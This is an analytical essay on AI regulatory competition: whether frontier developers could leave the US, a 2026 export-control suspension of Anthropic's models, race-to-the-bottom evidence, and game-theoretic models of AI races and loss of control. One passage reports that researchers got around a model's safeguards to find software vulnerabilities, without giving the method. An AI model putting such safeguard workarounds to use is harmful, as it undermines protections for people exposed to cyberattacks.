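Both arguments describe real incentives, but there is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters, or choosing where to train a model, to avoid a safety rule. This is only weak evidence that none will, because binding frontier rules are new and, so far, fairly cheap to follow. A company might also choose a site partly for its lax rules and cite cheap electricity as the reason.

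In the closest recent case, the company wanted more restrictions than the government did. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk". London's mayor then invited the company to move there, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. PYMNTS, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the British government was also planning to approach Anthropic. In April, The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026) reported that the company was expanding in London, but it kept its base in San Francisco.

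### Barriers to leaving the United States

A frontier developer would find it hard to move its computing power to another country. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, written during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Leicht wrote that the company had about a million chips coming online through a single Amazon project. The public AI computers of the whole European Union had roughly 57,000. The two totals count different chips, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The EU's planned "gigafactories", large sites for AI computing, will not open before 2028. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and moving would have meant restarting that process in a smaller capital market.

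Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could also stop a company that wanted to leave despite these drawbacks. Export rules already cover advanced chips, and shipping them abroad counts as an export even if they stay within the same company. Under a separate emergency law, the president can freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president can use both powers without a new vote in Congress. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees.

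A company that left its American chips behind would struggle to replace them. The US government could press chip manufacturers to refuse the company's orders, since they depend on American equipment and software. International banks that do business in the United States would also have reason to refuse the company as a customer. Redwood Research concludes that companies cannot credibly threaten to leave, although they have used that threat to oppose regulation before.

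Sceptics doubt that a president would use these powers. The administration has allowed some chip sales to China, and American companies are helping to build data centres in the Gulf. Redwood Research replies that chip sales earn money for American companies and spread American technology, whereas a developer's departure would do neither. That difference makes intervention likely, but the decision would depend on the president's priorities.

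A developer that moved its headquarters to Europe but kept renting American data centres would still depend on the US government, which, as Leicht points out, could restrict its remote access to them. The move might still free the company from some rules on American companies.

The more serious objection is that developers could move gradually. Over several years, the location of new chips matters more than the location of old ones. The French developer Mistral already hires people from American laboratories and buys American chips without opposition from the US government. Leicht recommends that allied democracies attract a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business, to make them less dependent on one government. He suggests that host countries offer low taxes and rules on training data at least as permissive as America's. No single step would look like a departure,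 although Redwood Research expects the US government to resist even a gradual one.

These barriers protect only the United States, because a smaller country could not cut a departing company off from the world's chips and banks. They also don't stop a company from moving between American states, although moving from California to Texas would not avoid a Californian rule that applied to sales in California.

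### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

The US government can act quickly against a frontier developer. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either one. The two are versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

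The order covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful residents, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

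The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it complied and developed a filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the risk of another shutdown could have threatened Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

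The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The order also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. Four House members from both parties asked the department for its evidence and criteria, and a customer sued. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the department's export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

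None of this restored access that day. A company that eventually wins in court may still lose weeks of sales, so the government can pressure companies even when its authority is doubtful.

The department may have more authority to stop a developer from moving abroad than to stop foreigners from using its model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreign user's question releases the technology behind a model, because the user never sees the model's parameters. Giving someone the parameters probably does release it, and a company moving abroad would have to take them with it. No standing rule specifically lists parameters as a controlled export, since the administration abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have done so. But the June order shows that the department can impose a licence requirement on one company in an afternoon.

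The order also led some foreign governments to doubt that they could depend on American AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). This gave them a reason to want developers outside American control, so they may offer more to attract developers. Developers also have more reason to keep some of their computing abroad.

The president has the power to keep developers in the country, but they won't necessarily face strict rules there. The administration that suspended Anthropic's models has also tried to override state safety laws. If a president thinks a rule is holding American companies back, the easier course is to weaken it, and the companies then have no need to move.

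## Whether governments loosen their rules to compete

A government may weaken a rule just because it fears that companies will leave or that foreign rivals will get ahead, even if no company has left. *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011) argues that even if lower standards attract no investment, politicians who believe they do may lower them anyway. If other governments respond by lowering their own standards, the result is a race to the bottom.

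### A game between two governments

Suppose countries A and B each choose strict or lax rules for their developers. If only one country is lax, it takes business worth 4 points from the other. Each country with lax rules also causes 6 points of harm, half at home and half in the other country. If both are strict, both score zero.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A 0, B 0 | A −7, B +1 |
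| A is lax | A +1, B −7 | A −6, B −6 |

A does better with lax rules whatever B does. If B is strict, A scores +1 instead of 0, and if B is lax, A scores −6 instead of −7. The same is true for B, so both choose lax rules and score −6, although each would score 0 if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the usual way to model a race to the bottom.

The outcome changes if most of the harm, say 5 of the 6 points, stays in the country that causes it.

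| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B −1 |
| A is lax | A −1, B −5 | A −6, B −6 |

Each country now does better with strict rules whatever the other does, so there is no race. In general, a government gains from lax rules if the business they attract is worth more than the country's share of the harm. With these numbers, it chooses strict rules when more than two-thirds of the harm falls at home. The second table therefore fits a biased hiring program, which mostly harms people in the country that allows it. The first table fits a disaster that reaches every country, since most of the victims would live abroad.

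Whether a government loosens its rules depends as much on how much it stands to gain as on where the harm falls. Few if any frontier developers have moved to avoid a safety rule, so the business at stake may be small. But a government that expects its developers to win a decisive lead over a rival country's might value that lead at 10 points or 100, and would then choose lax rules even if all the harm fell at home.

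Laxer rules can leave countries better off. Suppose two countries each score −7 under a strict rule, because of lost output, and would each score −6 without it. Both would gain by dropping the rule. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire 1996) therefore distinguishes the question of whether competition makes rules laxer from the question of whether people end up worse off. Some legal scholars argue that competition between American states is efficient, but Engel, a law professor, objected that they had little evidence.

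### Rules that governments never adopt

Competition can also keep low standards from rising. If both countries in the first table start with lax rules, each scores −6, and a country that tightens its rules alone drops to −7. The environmental policy scholar Gareth Porter called this being "stuck at the bottom". *Stuck In the Mud?* (1997) similarly proposed that competition for world markets slows improvement in environmental policy unless countries cooperate.

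Regulatory chill, in which governments hold back from raising standards for fear of competitors, is hard to detect because no law is repealed. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) suggest an indirect test in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*. If governments raise their standards soon after their competitors do, fear of those competitors was probably holding them back before.

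Regulatory chill, in which governments hold off on new rules for fear of becoming less competitive, may matter more than repeal for frontier AI, because few countries had any frontier rules to repeal at the start of 2025.

### Evidence from labour standards

Davies and Vadlamannati used an index of workers' rights to organise, bargain and strike in 148 developing countries between 1985 and 2002. They compared each country's standard with the average elsewhere, giving more weight to larger economies, and found that the two moved together. When standards elsewhere fell by one standard deviation, a country lowered its own by 3.8%. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in written law, which suggests that governments kept their laws but stopped acting on violations. The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), covers 135 countries and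 reports that competition was strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

Countries may copy each other's improvements as well as each other's cuts, so standards that move together do not prove a race downwards. Davies and Vadlamannati infer one because average standards fell over the period.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi separately tested whether countries lower their standards after their competitors do, using only cases in which competitors' standards had worsened overall from one year to the next. They also measured competition more precisely, by how similar two countries' exports were and how much the competitor sold. By this measure, China puts more competitive pressure on Cambodia than the reverse. The study used two datasets, covering 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. In both, countries did not reliably lower their standards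 after their competitors had. They also did not reliably raise them after competitors improved, so there was no sign of regulatory chill.

The findings may conflict partly because the two studies looked at different kinds of competition. Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied competition for export customers. Governments that want data centres and AI companies are competing for investment, so Davies and Vadlamannati's worrying result comes from the more relevant kind of competition. But Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's reassuring result comes from a better study design, which they left for later research to apply to investment.

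Trade can also raise or lower standards. In the theoretical model in Im and McLaren's *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, countries open to trade choose stricter labour standards than closed ones because they are richer and can afford them. Once countries are open, however, more competitors can lead them to lower those standards again.

### Evidence from environmental rules

*'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* by Holzinger and Sommerer tracks legal changes to 17 environmental limits, such as the lead content of petrol, in 24 mostly European countries from 1970 to 2005. Of 918 changes, 865 made the rules stricter and 53 made them laxer. Sixteen of those 53 were technical, resulting from a new way of measuring car exhaust.

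This is strong evidence against a general race to the bottom in written environmental law, but weaker evidence that competition is harmless. Membership of the EU and of international environmental bodies was associated with stricter limits, and Holzinger and Sommerer argue that governments and companies "race to Brussels" to escape competition. A common European limit prevents members from undercutting one another. No comparable body sets limits for both the United States and China.

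The count also treats a country's first limit as a tightening, however weak, and it leaves out enforcement. Several Eastern European countries had extremely strict limits on paper but did not enforce them.

Holzinger and Sommerer distinguish product standards, such as exhaust limits for cars, from process standards, such as limits on what a factory may discharge. In theory, competition should put more downward pressure on process standards, because a country can keep out a dirty car more easily than a clean product from a dirty factory. In their data, both kinds became stricter. Rules for frontier AI can be of either kind. A required test before release resembles a product standard, while a limit on training or internal use resembles a process standard.

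The evidence for a race to the bottom is stronger among American states. In *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, Woods (2006) found that states adjusted their enforcement of surface-mining rules when it was stricter than that of competing states. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods studied 35 years of mining and air-pollution enforcement and again found the lopsided pattern that such a race would produce. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents, so competition and party politics can reinforce each other.

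Many US states have also passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread.

Comparisons between countries are more reassuring. *The Environment and Globalization* (Frankel 2003) surveyed the statistical work and found little evidence that openness to trade undermines environmental rules. One likely reason for the difference is that companies move more readily between American states than abroad. Cost also matters, and Holzinger and Sommerer note that competition does drive down taxes on capital, which affect companies more directly than the modest cost of most pollution rules.

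The labour and mining studies both suggest that competition does the most damage to enforcement, which a count of AI laws would not show. EU enforcement against frontier developers is only months old, so there is not yet much to measure.

### American federal policy

Politicians who loosen AI rules often cite competition with China. On its own, this is weak evidence that competition caused the change, because people who dislike a rule for other reasons can use the same argument. The timing of a change and the rules it targets are better evidence of why a government made it.

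President Trump repealed his predecessor's AI order soon after taking office in January 2025. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes the administration's claim that the order's "onerous" requirements would threaten American technological leadership. Trump has also argued that rules would leave the country second to China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, later defended the repeal by pointing to the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He complained that the old order had held back American companies with no regard for whether China would hold back its own.

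The timing of Trump's repeal of Biden's AI executive order fits ideology better than competition with China. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, months before DeepSeek's success, and had attacked the order for imposing left-wing ideas as well as for hindering innovation. China had required security assessments for public AI services since 2023, though they dealt largely with content, so Trump was not matching a laxer Chinese rule. Americans feared China's technical progress, and that fear doesn't depend on how strict Chinese rules are.

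The campaign against state laws followed a similar course. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump tried again with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Lobbying explains much of this campaign. Abiri reports that in March 2025, before the House vote, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for relief from state rules. OpenAI argued that these rules could weaken national security, and offered a voluntary partnership with the government. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Companies would have reason to ask for this even without Chinese rivals, because it would save them the cost of complying with state laws.

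The order's targets also suggest more than one motive. The order singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, on the grounds that the law might force models to give false answers. A rule about bias in hiring or lending does little to slow frontier research, so competition with China does not explain the opposition well.

### Delays in Europe and Britain

The EU's omnibus law of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as hiring programs, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It also presented the law as a way to cut costs and make Europe more competitive. In April 2025 the Commission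 had already said it was committed to making Europe a global leader in AI, and had asked companies how to lighten the Act's burden on smaller innovators.

The unfinished standards explain the timing well, since without a delay companies would have faced duties that nobody had fully spelled out. Competition helps explain why the Commission chose a delay over a faster effort to finish the standards.

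The delay did not extend to frontier developers, which fits the game between governments. Europe has an interest in protecting its many companies that use or sell high-risk systems. It has few frontier developers, so most of the cost of its frontier rules falls on American companies. But ordinary lobbying would produce the same pattern, because European companies would want lower costs even without foreign rivals.

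Britain, which delayed a promised AI bill, is a clearer case of a rule never adopted. According to Abiri, policymakers worried that overly prescriptive rules might deter investment, which is the kind of competition Davies and Vadlamannati describe. But ministers also said they wanted a more comprehensive bill, which takes longer to agree on. No British frontier rule became weaker, so a count of changes in the law would miss the delay.

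### Rules that became stricter

China both loosened and tightened its rules. A 2023 draft would have required licences for generative AI services in general and held providers to a standard of accuracy they could not realistically meet. The final measures dropped both requirements. Abiri reports that Reuters called the result "far less onerous" and said Beijing wanted to support the industry. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, argues that such leniency gives Chinese companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. Abiri cautions that outsiders have to infer the government's motives from its public statements because its deliberations are secret.

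The final measures still forced the Chinese company Baidu to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. China has since added rules on labelling, cybersecurity and ethics review. It has kept strict control over political content even though this slows its companies, perhaps because its leaders see uncontrolled speech as a danger at home. The game predicts strict rules for that kind of harm.

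California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier AI while the federal government was trying to stop them. California's law is the strongest evidence of the three against a race to the bottom, because California has the most to lose if developers leave. Competition may still explain why its legislators dropped the audit requirement that Illinois adopted, since Illinois has no comparable group of developers to protect. But local companies' influence over local politicians could also explain the difference.

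Binding frontier rules were therefore more common at the end of 2026 than at the start of 2025, despite the federal campaign. Competition appears to have weakened some rules and delayed others, but lobbying, cost or ideology can also explain nearly every case. It is harder to know which stricter rules governments would have passed without foreign competitors.

### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

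Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the case for loosening rules the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters want to win the race before dealing with the risks. He accepts their aim of national security but argues that deregulation does not achieve it. The strategy works only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow development enough to affect the race, and arriving first adds more security than rushing removes.

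A country seems unlikely to keep a lead in advanced AI for long. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though private AI investment in the United States in 2024 was more than ten times China's. Abiri explains that leads shrink because computing becomes cheaper, developers publish their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers. A country that drops its safeguards to move faster therefore gains a lead of only months, while the risks it accepts last.

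Those figures are old, and some of his evidence makes the convergence look greater than it is. The gap on one knowledge test shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, but any gap shrinks as both models approach the maximum score. Still, Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 also put the leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, only months behind the best closed ones.

Abiri's evidence that safety rules cause little delay is weaker, because most of it comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. But regulators choose which companies may take part, and those companies may be better prepared than others. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, but even a ten-month review would erase the lead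 of many AI developers. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can be costly, citing American banking rules that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' expenses.

On security, he argues that every stage of AI development becomes more dangerous without oversight. The near-term dangers are cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda. Later, models may help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually developers may build systems that nobody can control. A country that races to develop these abilities will soon face rivals who have them too, and it will have fewer safeguards of its own.

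People who favour racing can reply that a lead can itself improve safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". A lead also gives a developer more time to be careful. A developer six months ahead can test for four months and still release first, which is impossible with a lead of one month. Even a short lead gives defenders the preparation period that AISI described. And if early advantages build on each other, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2018, a lead of months could matter a great deal.

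Supporters of racing say that a lead makes caution possible. This is a good argument against a rule that would delay a developer by longer than its lead, but it doesn't justify deregulation in general, because a lead makes people safer only if someone uses it for safety. A developer with no duty to test may use all of a six-month lead to get further ahead, and its government will probably still fear losing the lead. A rule that requires four months of testing would make the developer use part of that lead for caution.

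Rules are easier to defend when they take little time to follow. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident takes far less time than a developer's lead over its rivals, so dropping these duties would add almost nothing to that lead. The national security argument for loosening rules applies mainly to long reviews before release and limits on training, which neither the EU nor any American state currently imposes.

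## Why a large prize for being first lowers safety

The winner's advantage is how much more a competitor gains by building a system first rather than second. Competitors can easily accept a delay of a few months when this advantage is small, but they will resist it if the first to build a very powerful system gains something that nobody who comes later can get. Several models explain how a large winner's advantage can lead competitors to take risks that all of them would rather avoid, and when it does not.

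### How teams in a race trade safety for speed

Much later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winning team chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the precautions other teams took.

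A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity is therefore how much more a team values its own success than a rival's, and it can be high because the teams hate each other or because the prize for winning is large.

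Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e, provided the AI works, which has probability s. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, which matters only if the team wins. Teams settle where the gain equals the cost:

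(ε/μ) × s × e = ε × (1/n), which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, every team takes full precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas. At that value, the most capable team possible leads the least capable by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
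|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity raises the danger because a team gains more by beating its rivals, while a disaster is no worse for it than before. The teams themselves end up worse off. When five teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, each has an expected payoff of 0.08, compared with 0.2 if all five took full precautions.

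More teams usually make a disaster more likely. Each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but a little extra speed helps it as much as before. Similarly, in a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

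The model's most surprising result is that knowing teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. To win, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by the size of that lead. If the leader were any safer than its lead divided by enmity, the runner-up would find that risk worthwhile. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. A race is therefore very dangerous when every team knows it is close, whereas teams that don't know how close they are cannot react in this way.

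The model leaves out a great deal. Each team chooses once and cannot watch its rivals, negotiate with them or change its mind. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but some may not.

### Two states that can race or pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with two states that want to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Each state either races, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. The result depends on four quantities. The capability gap is how far one state is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing. C is how bad a catastrophe from lost control would be relative to a safe win, so a C of 5 means that the catastrophe is five times as bad as winning safely is good. Sigma (σ) is uncertainty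 about the technology. When it is low, the more capable state almost always wins.

A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a risk it would not create by pausing. Losing control is a catastrophe for both states.

The 15% is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a comparable catastrophe. Those researchers were judging advanced AI in general, but the model's input should be the danger a state adds by racing instead of pausing.

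The paper's appendix gives two thresholds for two equally capable states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. In both formulas, 0.5 is each state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and 1.5 is the 15% risk divided by σ.

- A state pauses if its rival also pauses when C ≥ (1/0.15) × (1 − exp(−1.5)) × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6.
- A state pauses even if its rival races when C ≥ (0.85/0.15) × (exp(1.5) − 1) × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9.

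These thresholds separate three of the model's four outcomes. The fourth, subversion, occurs only when one state is ahead. In the table's example, the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| Outcome | What the states do | Cost of catastrophe, C |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6, equal states |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | 1.6 to 8.9, equal states |
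| Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9, equal states |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 1.4 to 3.6, one state well ahead |

Subversion happens because the laggard has only a 12% chance of winning if both states pause. Racing while the leader pauses raises that chance to 38%, which is worth the added danger to the laggard unless a catastrophe would be very harmful. The leader is likely to win anyway, so it would rather not risk a catastrophe to make its victory more certain.

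A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for equal states drop from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also lowers both thresholds, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the thresholds would be 2.9 and 5.2, so the states would race at costs where the original model allows restraint.

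Roussel and colleagues' 2026 model differs from Armstrong and colleagues' older one mainly because a state must choose between racing and pausing, with nothing in between. Roussel and colleagues present their model as a departure because a catastrophe can do more harm than a win does good. This difference is smaller than it looks, because their preferences convert to an enmity of W / (1 + C) on the older model's scale. A very harmful catastrophe is therefore equivalent to low enmity, and teams with low enmity are careful in the older model too.

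The model's "pause" is also milder than the moratorium the authors have in mind. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and wins the prize. The model therefore fits a strict safety standard that both states follow at least as well as it fits a ban. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to look closely at the numbers they chose.

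### When assurance can end a race

In a trust game, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained. It defects only if it expects the other to defect. The same two states can be in either situation, depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Here are the payoffs for equal states when a catastrophe costs as much as a win is worth:

| C = 1 | B pauses | B races |
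|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.06, B 0.57 |
| A races | A 0.57, B 0.06 | A 0.28, B 0.28 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if inspectors proved beyond doubt that B had paused, A would race, because it would get 0.57 instead of 0.50. When a catastrophe is five times as costly, the payoffs change:

| C = 5 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A −0.43, B 0.08 |
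| A races | A 0.08, B −0.43 | A −0.33, B −0.33 |

A now prefers to pause if B does, since racing would reduce its payoff from 0.50 to 0.08. A would still race if it expected B to race. This is a trust game, and proof that B had paused would be enough to make A pause.

A does not need perfect proof that B will pause. With these payoffs, a 20% chance is enough for A to pause too. If C is 2, the game is still a trust game, but A would need to be about 79% sure. If C is 1, no degree of confidence is enough, and only a penalty for racing or a reward for restraint would change A's choice. Whether governments need only inspections or penalties as well therefore depends on which game they are in.

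*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust game. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. But a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. Rivals who expected the system to be built would have reason to attack before it was ready. Even if the state kept control, the system would give a few people enormous power, which could end democracy at home. A well-informed state that puts its own survival first would therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning the race.

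*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by revising the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. People who favour racing to build it would give mutual restraint 3 points, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner would dominate.

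With those numbers, racing is no longer always better than restraint, but it is never worse. Both score 3 against a restrained rival, while racing scores 1 and restraint 0 against a rival that races. A state with any doubt about its rival's restraint would therefore still race. This becomes a trust game only if mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation brings further benefits, such as joint safety research, and their case depends more on that claim than on their doubts about the prize.

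Tan's *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models the race as a game in which each player compares the value of going first with the value of following. The expected loss from a misaligned system is the same for leader and follower, so it does not affect the comparison, however large it is. As a result, there is a range of prizes, which Tan calls the "Suicide Region", for which both players race even though they can expect to end up worse off by doing so.

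The models differ on what restraint achieves. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely, because it might still win and would then build a safe system. In Tan's model, the danger is the same whoever goes first. A government that thinks its rival will build a dangerous system regardless is in a situation closer to Tan's model, and warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be will not slow it down. It would need a reason to think that holding back changes what the rival does.

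Competitors can also respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, that rises at a steady rate. A firm whose capabilities exceed the threshold risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. In one stable pattern, the leader goes a certain distance past the threshold and then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour this pattern. But the firms may also race without end, and under some assumptions this can happen even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

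According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, firms find this kind of pacing harder to sustain when they can hide their capabilities. This limits Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge is dangerous. Teams are safer without knowledge they could use only to decide how much to skimp on safety, but ignorance harms competitors who would hold back as long as they could see their rivals doing the same.

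### An experiment with a simulated AI race

Models assume that players calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people actually do. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, safe development moved a company forward 1 step and unsafe development moved it 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 units, compared with 1 for safe development. Against an unsafe rival, it earned 2 units, compared with 0.6. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The company furthest ahead at the end won 100 units.

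A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all it had earned. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two hypotheses: that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and that people with a greater taste for risk would make more unsafe choices. But participants made unsafe choices about equally often at 60% and 90%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict how they played. The experimenters added the 10% version later.

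The researchers then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people copied a rival's unsafe move. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. People who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

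The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Participants who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead, but after two safe moves this effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis also took the first round into account. Among participants who had just taken a risk against a safe rival, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with those further ahead more likely to take another risk. A new experiment is needed to confirm that falling behind causes recklessness.

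Copying is expected in a trust game, since each player's best move depends on the other's. But the experiment did not test whether assurance stops a race, because participants could not make promises or agree to inspections. Every participant also had a rival, so the results cannot show how much risk people would have taken without one. Taking risks was sometimes sensible. When the maximum risk was 10%, two players who always chose unsafe development could each expect about 61 units over nine rounds, compared with 59 if both always chose safe development.

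The results are even weaker evidence about states. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the company that suffered it, whereas the main fear about AI is harm to everyone. Participants decided alone, in moments and for small stakes, while a government has advisers, intelligence agencies, voters, officials who disagree with each other, and months to negotiate. After every round, participants also saw exactly what their rival had done, but governments rarely know that much about a foreign laboratory. The experiment supports the narrower claim that unsafe choices can spread between competitors who are not especially inclined to take risks.

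### Whether the first developer would dominate

The size of the prize is an assumption in all of these models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". That same year, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

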